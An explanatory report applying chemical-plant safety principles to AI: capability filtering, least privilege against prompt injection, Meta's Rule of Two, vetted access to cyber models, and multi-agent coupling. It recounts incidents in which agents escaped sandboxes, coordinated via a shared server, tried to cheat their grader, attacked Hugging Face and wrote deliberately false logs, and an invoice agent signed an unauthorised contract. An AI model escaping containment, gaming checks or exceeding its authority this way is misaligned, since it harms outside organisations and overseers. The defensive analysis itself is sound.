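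Restoring the largest protein model cost at most $79 of computing. If the cost rose in proportion to size, restoring a model a hundred times larger would cost less than $8,000. This extrapolates a long way from one family of models, but the estimate would have to be too low by a very large factor for computing costs alone to protect an open-weight model.

### Using a narrower model

An organisation that needs one task done may not need a general model. Suppose a hospital wants to sort referral letters by department. It could tell a general model to do nothing else, but that is a procedural safeguard, and the model keeps all its other capabilities. Or it could train a small classifier whose only possible outputs are the names of the hospital's twenty departments. The classifier can still send an urgent letter to the wrong place, and the hospital has to plan for that. But an analyst can list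 everything the classifier can do, which is impossible for the general model.

For tasks like this, the loss in performance can be small or nil. Rathi and Radford's two purpose-built models for marking medical words, with 122 million parameters between them, scored 0.88 out of 1 on web text, while a general-purpose model with 395 million scored 0.81. Chen and colleagues' small classifier scored 0.94, compared with 0.96 for the far larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

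Both examples are sorting tasks with a clear right answer. A small model that sorts well cannot draft the reply, answer an unexpected question or notice that the letter describes two patients, so a user who needs those things will go back to the general model. Substitution therefore suits many routine jobs but few of those that make general models attractive.

A narrow model can still be dangerous. Maiwald and colleagues point out that specialised protein models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, and that developers typically publish the models' weights. Like a small tank of phosgene, such a model can be very dangerous despite its limits.

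### When useful and dangerous knowledge overlap

A chemical plant can often replace a hazardous substance with a safer one. Dangerous knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge, because the same facts about how a virus enters a cell help people make both vaccines and weapons. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest suppressed model, the extra error was 0.16 on general questions and 0.59 on biology. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could tell medical text from other text but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer might struggle to make such a model refuse questions about one and answer questions about the other.

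Filtering training data probably works less well for cyber security than for biology. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, and Anthropic lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code at every level of access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls training-data methods an effective way to limit dual-use knowledge, including about cyber attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence. The second view fits the evidence better, since the experiments described here all dealt with biology, medicine or weapons of mass destruction. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but poorly for general tendencies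 such as rudeness. Hacking skill seems to draw on everything a model learns about programming, so filtering all of that out would leave the developer without a product to sell.

Developers may be able to avoid this choice. Some researchers train a model so that dangerous knowledge collects in one small part of its weights, which the developer can delete before general release. Maiwald and colleagues note that one training run then produces two models, one with the capability for trusted users and one without it. A pair like Fable and Mythos built this way would differ in how much dangerous knowledge they contain as well as in their safeguards.

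The other difficulty is that a capable model may still learn what its developer tried to withhold. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a language model trained on English documents, learned basic French from scraps quoted in those documents. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which is about filtering for quality, found that sufficiently large models can extract useful information even from very noisy text. Such models might also learn more from the dangerous documents a filter misses.

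Experiments on protein models give mixed evidence that filtering training data limits what a model can do. Models that had never seen certain virus families learned little about them from other viruses, which is encouraging. But Maiwald and colleagues gave a filtered model extra training on laboratory data about non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed. This recovered 63 per cent of the ability to predict the effects of viral mutations that the model had lost through filtering. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. Nobody has run such a test on a model that reasons as well as today's largest models.

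### Claiming that a capability is absent

Safety engineers would want evidence about how the developer built the model, as well as tests of the result. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI developers for tending to argue that a model is safe because tests on release found nothing bad. Aircraft makers have to show the decisions that made a crash unlikely, as well as test the aircraft. The paper adds that training data is too large for developers to design weapons knowledge out completely, which is consistent with the calculation of missed documents.

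A developer who claims that a model lacks a capability should be able to show at least this much:

- what the filter removed, at every stage of training, and how much dangerous text remained in a sample of real documents that experts checked by hand
- an unfiltered model of the same size that does well on the same test, since otherwise a low score may only mean that the test is too hard for any model of that size
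- results from a version that doesn't refuse, on questions that a model can't answer by guessing from their form
- how much fine-tuning restored the capability, in tokens, money and expert help, and what happened when the attackers also supplied the missing information
- whether training on permitted data brought any of it back

The third item is easy to get wrong. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer to WMDP's biology questions scores 46 per cent, almost as much as their unfiltered model scored. They had to remove every question that other models could answer from the choices alone.

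Even a good test of a model is weaker evidence than an empty tank. An inspector can see that a tank is empty, and it stays empty until someone brings more ammonia. Nobody can yet look into a model's weights and confirm that a skill is missing, so the developer has to infer it from failures. As with the computer runs for passive cooling, after 300 independent failures at a task the developer can conclude only that the model probably succeeds less than once in 100 attempts. Someone who can try 1,000 times might still succeed ten times. A person with better prompts, a search engine or $80 of computing would also be using a different system from the one the developer tested.

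## Limiting who can use an AI system and what it can reach

An AI system's inventory includes its access and permissions as well as its skills. Nobody can yet confirm that a model lacks a dangerous skill, but the organisation that deploys it can list its access and permissions and take them away. A model that knows how to commit fraud can do much less harm if it has no bank account and cannot send messages.

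### An assistant with the clerk's password

Suppose a company of 200 people gives its accounts clerk an AI assistant that reads her email, searches company files and pays invoices. To save time, the IT department lets it log in as the clerk. (All figures for this company are illustrative.)

| | What the assistant has |
|---|---|
| Data | The clerk's mailbox, 400,000 company files including payroll and contracts, suppliers' bank details |
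| Tools | Reading, sending and deleting email; opening, changing and deleting files; paying from an account that holds $2 million |
| Outward channels | Email to any address, web pages, links that share files, payments |
| Credential | The clerk's password, which never expires |

The strict test for the ammonia tank assumed that every safeguard had failed. Applied to an AI system, the test assumes that the model does the most harmful thing its permissions allow. It could empty the account, copy every file to a stranger, delete the originals and write to customers in the clerk's name. Gutfraind and Bier likewise advise designers to treat a language model as a possible adversary.

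The assumption is reasonable because of prompt injection. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell the two apart. An email that looks like an invoice may tell the assistant to forward the payroll files, and the assistant may obey. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes this as a fundamental, unsolved weakness of all large language models. Developers train models to resist such text and add filters to catch it. But Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) that these defences make attacks harder but cannot guarantee to stop them all.

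So an attacker doesn't need the clerk's password. Anyone who can send her an email has some chance of using the assistant's permissions.

### Least privilege

The standard way to limit access is least privilege, one of eight design principles set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). Under this principle, every program and user should have only the access the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer privileged programs that can affect one another, and fewer to check when something goes wrong.

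An ordinary program with too much access may run for years without doing harm, because it only does what its code specifies. An AI agent chooses its actions as it goes, partly based on text that strangers wrote, so those strangers could get it to use permissions it never needs for its work.

Another of the principles is that a system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. Suppose the company creates a folder about planned redundancies. If the assistant works from a list of forbidden folders and the administrator forgets to add this one, the assistant can read it, and probably nobody will notice. If it works from a list of permitted folders, the same lapse means the assistant can't read the folder. Someone who needs the folder will complain, and the administrator can then decide whether to allow access.

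### Five cuts

The company now reduces the assistant's access in five steps. Each row of the table includes the cuts above it and shows the worst an attacker could do.

| Cut | Money | Information |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 million at once | Everything copied out, changed or deleted |
| Read-only access to files and stored email | $2 million at once | Everything copied out, but the originals survive |
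| At most $5,000 a payment and $20,000 a day | $100,000, if someone checks the account every five working days | Same |
| Payments only to 60 approved suppliers | $100,000, all of it to suppliers on the list | Same |
| Credentials that expire after 15 minutes | Same | A thief with a stolen credential gets about 9,000 files; an attacker who controls the assistant still gets everything |
| No outward route except those payments | Same | Almost nothing leaves, but the clerk may read false summaries |

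**Payment limits** need the daily figure, or 400 payments of $5,000 would empty the account.

A list of approved payees helps only if the assistant cannot edit it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people. For example, one employee could enter a new supplier's bank details and another could confirm them by telephone. A dishonest supplier already on the list could still receive $100,000, but the company would know which supplier to sue.

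**Expiring credentials** limit how much a thief can copy. At ten files a second, copying all 400,000 takes about 11 hours, but a credential that expires after 15 minutes allows only 9,000. Expiring credentials do little against an attacker who works through the assistant, because it receives a new credential for each task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that stopping an agent may not cancel a credential that another service has already received, so the company has to be able to stop the agent and cancel the credential.

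**Closing the outward routes** does most to protect the files. The assistant can still draft an email, but the clerk has to send it. Some routes are easy to miss. If the assistant's answer includes an image from a website, the clerk's computer may send data to that site when it loads the image. A payment can also carry a message, because the 500,000 possible amounts between one cent and $5,000 are enough to pass a five-digit number to a dishonest supplier. The company can close most of that route by requiring every amount to match a purchase order.

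The payment limits are active safeguards because the bank's software has to check each payment, and the strict test assumes that this check fails. To limit the loss if that happens, the company can pay invoices from a separate account with no overdraft that holds only one week's money, say $60,000. If the limits and the supplier list both fail, the company can then lose at most $60,000 before the next top-up, instead of $2 million. Similarly, if the assistant has no access to the payroll files, nobody can obtain them through it.

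An agent can make mistakes without exceeding any of its limits. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and renews it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount are acceptable, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI recommends identifying the most serious action an agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. For new commitments, the company using the agent should require that decision before payment.

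### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Restricting what an AI assistant can reach limits the damage if it is hijacked. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs that make an assistant harder to hijack. All six follow the principle that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

| Design | How the office assistant would work | What a malicious email can still do |
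|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of commands and never sees the results | Nothing, but the assistant cannot discuss what it found |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of steps before opening any email | Change the content of a step, such as an amount |
| Map-reduce | A separate model with no tools reads each file and reports only whether it is an invoice | Get itself counted as an invoice |
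| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another, with no tools, reads the email | Corrupt what the reader passes on |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a program, which then handles the email | Corrupt the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system drops the clerk's request before the model writes its answer | Mislead the answer; this design guards against bad text in the request itself |

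Suppose the clerk asks an assistant with the dual design to pay the paper supplier's invoice. The planning model asks the reading model to find the amount and account number in the email. Ordinary software stores both under labels, shows the planner only the labels, and fills in the real values when it makes the payment. No words from the email reach the planner, so the email cannot add a step. But if the email contains a fraudster's account number, the assistant carries out the plan correctly and pays the fraudster.

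CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, closes part of this gap. It is a version of the fifth design, in which the planner turns the user's request into a short program. The software that runs the program records where each value came from and checks the value against a policy before any tool uses it. The company's policy could require account numbers to come from its supplier register. A number from an email would fail the check, however convincing the email was.

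CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark that includes handling email and bank payments, with its security guarantees in place. A system without the defence completed 84 per cent. That loss seems acceptable for an assistant that handles money. However, the guarantees depend on the quality of the policies, which somebody has to write and keep up to date. They also don't cover false summaries, which can mislead the clerk even if the system uses no tools.

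Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness under most of these designs, because the choice and order of its actions rarely need to depend on what an email says. An exception is a request such as "reply to this email with the information the sender wants", where the sender has a legitimate influence on what the assistant looks up. A malicious sender could get it to add confidential material to the reply in a form the clerk cannot see, so she might approve the draft even after reading it carefully. For replies like these, the assistant should search only files that the sender is allowed to see.

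The designs work by preventing an agent from doing arbitrary tasks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. A company gives up some of what made the general system attractive to get one it can analyse, as it does when it uses a small classifier to sort hospital letters.

### Meta's Rule of Two

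Meta offers developers a simpler check. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside

The office assistant began with all three. The company could remove A by letting it read email only from trusted senders, though an attacker may have taken over a trusted sender's account. It could remove B by keeping the assistant away from private files and the bank, but then the assistant could not pay invoices. Or it could restrict C by letting the assistant pay only approved suppliers and having a person send its emails. Meta accepts this kind of restriction, and the five cuts are much the same kind.

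An agent may also change its combination during a session. It can search the web and then open internal files, as long as it permanently loses its ability to communicate before opening them. Any malicious text it picked up on the web is still in its memory, but the agent can no longer send the files out.

The rule is easy to remember and catches the most dangerous combination of properties. But it only counts the properties and doesn't measure how much of each an agent has, so an agent that can spend $50 counts the same as one that can spend $2 million. Meta says that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. A company should therefore use the rule alongside least privilege.

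### Choosing the users

Limits on what an assistant can reach protect little if the wrong people can use it. If all 200 employees can use the clerk's assistant, any of them can ask it what their colleagues earn. The assistant should act with the permissions of whoever is asking, which is why OpenAI advises tying each task to the person who started it.

If a model is dangerous in itself, its developer has to choose who can use it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cyber security. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to let only a small group of testers use its advanced cyber abilities at first. Access to those abilities would then widen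 through Daybreak Blue, one of two levels of vetted access that OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) had introduced in August.

Refusals alone would not have been enough. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that people had designed to get around its restrictions on cyber attacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of 59 per cent:

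1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59

OpenAI adds classifiers and monitoring, so the real chance should be lower, but limiting who can try is a useful further layer.

At the end of November, according to OpenAI's help pages, access stood as follows.

| Model | Ordinary users | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
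| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Only with separate approval |

So Daybreak Blue had not by itself given users the wider access to Astra that OpenAI described in September. Individuals can apply for Blue, but normally only organisations can get Red. OpenAI reviews an applicant's identity, intended use and ability to strengthen cyber security. Even after approval, the looser settings stay off until an administrator enables them, which follows Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default. OpenAI announced the most specialised of these models in *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November, and said it had trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

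Vetting users is likely to reduce how often accounts are stolen, but it leaves the worst case unchanged, because a thief who steals an approved account gets the same abilities as its owner. Suppose each approved account has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stolen each year. OpenAI would then expect about one theft every 20 years with 50 testers, and about five a year with 5,000 users. Starting with few users gives the developer time to find weaknesses. The developer can also withdraw access later, which it can't do once it has published the weights.

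Restricting an AI system burdens legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been getting high refusal rates from several developers' models. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), some security researchers complain that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the protections removed. If those models are nearly as capable as Astra, the restriction mostly burdens defenders, so OpenAI would need to review it whenever a strong open-weight model appears.

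### Limits that existed only on paper

Developers who test a model's hacking skills usually run it in an isolated network of made-up companies. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that some of these tests were not isolated. Anthropic began a review after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

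Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the tests. Neither company knew. While looking for their fictional targets, the models broke into the real systems of three organisations over the internet, mostly believing that these were part of the exercise. One model carried on after recognising that a target was real, while another stopped. The earliest incident dated from April, and Anthropic found it in late July. Anthropic had managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

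The false statement probably did harm of its own, because it gave the models a reason to think nothing they found could be real. Anthropic says the models might have behaved differently if it had told them they had internet access.

Reading a random sample of 1,000 records would probably have missed the problem. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, so the chance of finding even one would have been about 4 per cent. A technician who tried to open an outside web page from one of the affected machines would have found the connection at once. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that such faults last because people notice when a system wrongly refuses them access, but normal use doesn't reveal a path that should be closed.

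The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar mistake with much milder results. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the institute gave two OpenAI models more access inside a simulated network than it had intended. It had switched off the internet for all the tests, so the error affected what the test measured but gave the models no route to anyone outside.

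Anthropic's case also shows a weakness in the Rule of Two. An agent on a test machine with internet access but no private data has only properties A and C, so it passes. Anthropic now considers advanced agents a substantial threat even where there is no sensitive information, because they can harm other people's systems. A developer who applies the rule should count everything the agent can reach as well as what its owner has given it.

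The office clerk's company can check its own limits in an afternoon. Using the assistant's account and credentials, a technician tries to:

- open a payroll file and change an ordinary one
- send an email to an outside address and load an outside web page
- pay $5,001 to an approved supplier, and $10 to an account that is not on the list
- use a credential 16 minutes after the system issued it

All of these attempts should fail. The technician should make them directly instead of asking the model to, because the model might refuse, which would hide any limit that does not work.

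### How permissions creep back

Even a limit that passes these tests may not last. In March the clerk wants the assistant to rename files, so the IT department lets it change them. In May a director wants it to send receipts to customers, so it regains permission to send email outside the organisation. In July an urgent payment to a new supplier fails, and someone lets the assistant edit the supplier list. Each request is reasonable, but the change made in May is enough to let an attacker copy out every file the assistant can read.

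The danger usually comes from a combination of permissions, so OpenAI recommends reviewing each new tool together with the ones an agent already has. OpenAI also warns that an update may give a read-only connection the ability to change data without anyone requesting it, and advises blocking new actions until their owner has reviewed them.

It is hard to say how far this has gone in practice. OpenAI's guide gives no figures on the permissions that deployed agents hold. Its checklist for security chiefs begins with an inventory of every agent, including what each one can reach and do, which suggests that many companies don't have one. Without one, neither they nor anyone else can measure the problem. Companies could start by removing any permissions an agent hasn't used in the past three months.

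Permissions that expire unless someone renews them would also help, because forgetting to renew them would reduce access. But the limits have to be bearable. Saltzer and Schroeder made ease of use one of their principles so that people would apply protection routinely, and OpenAI warns that too much friction pushes users towards tools with less oversight. If the clerk gets tired of approving every email and gives her password to another assistant she found online, the company is back to the first row of the table without its IT department knowing.

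## Limiting interactions among AI agents, tools and shared models

Suppose the company with the accounts assistant adds a second agent, which answers customers' emails and leaves notes for the first in a shared folder. The support agent reads untrustworthy email and can write notes, but cannot see private data. The accounts assistant can open payroll files and pay suppliers, but reads only internal documents. Each agent passes Meta's Rule of Two, so an administrator who reviewed them one at a time would approve both. Together, though, they have all three dangerous properties, because a malicious email could get the support agent to write a note that the accounts assistant then obeys.

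### Perrow's measures in an AI deployment

Perrow looked for parts that affect one another in hidden ways and for a lack of slack between them, and the company could end up with both without anyone planning it.

| Link | At the company | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agents read one another's output | The support agent's notes reach the accounts assistant | The second agent treats the first one's mistake as a fact |
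| Shared memory and files | Six agents use one supplier list | One bad entry misleads all six |
| One model behind several products | The agent that pays invoices and the agent that checks them run on the same model | Both overlook the same fake invoice |
| Fast chains of tool calls | An agent makes 40 calls while a person reads about the first | The damage is done before anyone can object |

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, thought it plausible that many AI systems would be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Operators cannot see inside the models, and errors may spread faster than anyone can stop them. Monitors and tripwires add parts that can fail unnoticed, and they may lead people to trust the system too much.

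In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy add availability and incompleteness to Perrow's complexity and coupling. Models are widely available, since almost anyone can run one but few people can build a reactor. They are incomplete in the sense that they work only up to a certain level of accuracy. Bianchi and colleagues credit Chan's workshop paper *Loss of control* (2021) with the point that models may do harm when real data differ from their training data.

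Availability increases the number of places where an accident can start, whereas incompleteness makes each system harder to analyse, because Perrow's accidents need several failures at once. Suppose 20 agents are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, an error rate few chemical plants would accept in their parts. If the errors are independent, two or more agents are wrong together 26 per cent of the time.

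Some of these claims are now out of date. Bianchi and colleagues wrote that few systems connected models to one another, and that AI systems could not take up tasks they were not designed for. Neither was true by 2026. Maas feared that AI would give few recognisable warnings before a serious accident. There have been warnings, but he was right that people might not recognise them.

### Experiments with teams of agents

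Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. The conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* explains that they developed a list of failure types from 150 records of agents at work, and that the full collection has more than 1,600. The list has 14 types in three groups. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an earlier version of the study divided the failures it found as follows:

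- 42 per cent came from the specification, such as unclear instructions or roles.
- 37 per cent came from agents misunderstanding or working against one another.
- 21 per cent came from poor checking of the result.

These are shares of the failures, so a designer can't use them to work out how often a team fails. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes the study's conclusion that better models alone will not remove all these failures, because a badly organised group can still fail even if its members are capable.

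*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which interactions among agents went wrong. In one, agents criticised each other's estimates until the agent that was right changed its estimate. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

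*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes using a similar list to spot problems early. The paper examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same faults occur in discussions that reach the right one. Perrow made the same complaint about accident investigators.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the most controlled comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure, giving every structure the same tools, instructions and computing budget. The table shows average success on two of the six task sets and the coordination overhead relative to a single agent.

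| Structure | How it works | Overhead | Financial analysis | Planning in a game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | Does everything itself | none | 35% | 57% |
| Independent | Agents work alone, and their answers are joined without comparison | 58% | 55% | 17% |
| Centralised | One agent assigns and checks the others' work | 285% | 63% | 28% |
| Decentralised | All agents debate | 263% | 61% | 33% |
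| Hybrid | A central agent, plus some debate | 515% | 60% | 35% |

Financial analysis splits naturally into separate enquiries, but each step in the game depends on the one before, and teams wasted effort dividing a three-step job. Across the task sets, adding agents tended to worsen results when a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not of the number of failed tasks. Measured by failed tasks, they put the amplification at only about 1.1 to 1.3, but the ratio varied widely. In the game, independent teams failed 83 per cent of the time against 43 per cent for one agent, or 1.9 times as often. In financial analysis, centralised teams failed 0.57 times as often as one agent.

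The independent teams did badly at least partly because nobody compared their answers, so the result is no argument for letting agents talk freely. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a formula for the value of a check. If *n* agents each make an error with probability *p*, and a central checker catches a share *d* of the errors, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

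If ten agents are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one uncaught error is 40 per cent without a checker and 12 per cent with one that catches three errors in four. If the checker runs on the same model as the agents and catches only one error in four, the chance is 32 per cent. These figures assume that the agents' errors are independent, which may not hold for agents that share a model or a notes file.

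### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI made a similar assumption about independence when it tested its models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describe what followed. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

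OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. But the sandboxes all installed software from one internal server, and agents found they could leave messages there for one another. They also found ways to reach the internet through the server.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note asking for a missing file | |
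| Late May | They exchanged notes and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this |
| 27 June | They used the server as a message board during a hacking test | Staff investigated an alert, found the board and let the test run on |
| 4–7 July | Their heavy use crashed the server | Staff secured and rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | They set up a new board | |
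| 11–13 July | About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face | |
| 19–20 July | They gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | Staff followed up a new alert, connected it to Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the July board. Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents tried to cheat the program that scored them, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked. The attack was based on a mistaken view of the scoring, so it did not improve their results.

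Messages from other agents changed what some agents did. One agent stopped because it judged that an action on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. Some agents read the message board and refused to take part.

### What the independence assumption missed

Suppose that breaking out takes three separate discoveries, and that each agent has a one-in-100 chance of making any one of them. (These figures are illustrative.) A single agent makes all three once in a million attempts. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them breaks out is about 0.12 per cent. If they share what they find, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery, and it is almost certain to succeed:

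(1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁰)³ ≈ 0.99998

An analyst who tested agents one at a time could have measured the one-in-100 figure perfectly and still been wrong about the group by a factor of more than 800. OpenAI's technical report similarly concludes that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that nobody sees when assessing each weakness separately.

The shared server is what Perrow called a common-mode connection. In his examples, such as Three Mile Island, no component was searching for other parts of the plant to affect. These agents were looking for ways around their limits, so an unused connection is more dangerous among capable agents than in a chemical plant.

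It is less clear whether this was a normal accident. The unexpected cooperation fits Perrow's theory, but staff had found the message board two weeks before the attack. OpenAI also had monitors, not running on these tests, that it says would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) recommends studying the properties of a system near an accident instead of seeking one root cause. That approach suits this case because the break-in required both a hidden connection and ordinary mistakes.

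METR's investigation was limited. Its team worked on site for six days, mainly covered the period from 7 to 13 July, and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though METR says such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says the unexplained removals were not important to its conclusions.

### Six ways to weaken the links

| Measure | What it does | What it costs |
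|---|---|---|
| One-way data flow | Agents send results to a checker and receive nothing from one another | They cannot ask questions or build on each other's work |
| Fixed message formats | An agent passes on a number or a choice from a list instead of free text | Details get lost, and badly formatted answers cause failures |
| Delays and rate limits | People have time to stop a mistake | Everything takes longer |
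| Separate credentials | Staff can trace and cancel one agent's access | More accounts to manage |
| Fewer agents | There are fewer possible links | Less work in parallel |
| A different model for checking | The checker is less likely to share the worker's blind spots | Another model to pay for and test, possibly a weaker one |

**One-way flow** would have mattered most in July. The agents needed to fetch software from the server, but not to leave anything there that other agents could read. How much limiting communication hurts performance depends on the task. In Kim and colleagues' tests of web browsing, teams that debated did 9 per cent better than one agent, while independent teams did 35 per cent worse.

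Fixed formats can cause many failures with weak models. *MASLab* (2025) found that when one multi-agent method ran on a small model, 57 per cent of its failures on a mathematics test were answers in the wrong format. Stronger models should make fewer of these errors. A fixed format can still leak information, as the payment amounts at the company could, so the designer should allow only as many values as the job needs.

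Delays help only if someone uses the time. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity that triggered them unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In that time, an agent making an outside call every five seconds would make 360 calls, and a limit of one a minute would cut that to 30. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a simpler delay, a screen asking the user to confirm an operation. Maas warns that people approve such requests out of habit, so a company should reserve the screen for actions it cannot undo.

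**Separate credentials** were not enough to stop OpenAI's agents from communicating. OpenAI removed the login that its sandboxes had shared, but agents had a new message board within about two days.

Putting fewer agents on each server quickly reduces the number of links between agents. Among 1,200 agents there are 719,400 pairs. If the developer splits them into 60 groups of 20, each with its own software server, only 11,400 pairs share a server. But 60 servers are more work to maintain, and an agent that can reach the internet can still find the other groups there.

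**Different models** help when their errors differ. Suppose a worker is wrong 10 per cent of the time and a checker misses one error in ten, leaving 1 per cent of answers wrong. If the checker shares a blind spot that causes half of the worker's errors, 5.5 per cent of answers stay wrong. If a different model shares only a tenth of the worker's errors, the figure is 1.9 per cent. Choosing a model with a different name does not guarantee that its errors will differ. Greenblatt (2026), summarising METR and Redwood's investigation, attributes about 5 per cent of the activity in July to GPT-5.6 Sol, a second OpenAI model that joined in with the first.

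The developer also faces research delays. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and was still holding back its largest planned run when it published its report in late August.

### Testing for independence

A design document that describes agents as isolated records only what the designers intended. A reviewer can test the claim in several ways:

- **Look for shared services.** The reviewer lists everything that two agents can both read or write, including software servers, logs, memory and the model itself.
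- **Plant a marker.** A technician writes a unique phrase everywhere one sandbox can write, then searches for it from another. This would very probably have exposed the link in May, when agents needed only the shared login to leave notes.
- **Count the failures in each batch.** If 1 per cent of runs try to reach the internet, independently, a batch of 1,000 should contain about ten such runs, and rarely more than 20. A batch with 60 suggests a common cause, although that could be a faulty task as well as a message board.
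- **Compare errors.** If a worker and a checker each get 100 of 1,000 test questions wrong, independent errors would coincide about ten times. If they coincide 60 times, the checker is much less useful than its own score suggests.
- **Keep records where agents cannot change them.** METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained deliberately false output, all of it small trials. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two may be describing different records, so a reviewer should ask which copy is out of reach.

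OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can together open a gap, so these tests have to be repeated. The Decoder reports that METR also wants investigators of future incidents to ask whether copies of a model colluded.

Tests don't cover channels that nobody thought of, so when assessing the worst case, the reviewer should treat all agents that share a service as one agent with their combined permissions. For the company, the reviewer would ask what the support agent and the accounts assistant could do together. EPA's worst-case rule, by contrast, treats two tanks with a closed valve between them as separate.

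### Easier to stop than a reactor

Maas also gives reasons to think AI is less like a nuclear plant than this comparison suggests. People can configure AI systems much more flexibly, and many AI decisions pass through slow human organisations, which have time to notice an error. A company that uses a model to sort letters can switch it off for a day and sort them by hand, so the service is loosely coupled in Perrow's terms. Unlike a reactor, the model also has no decay heat that must be removed after it is stopped.

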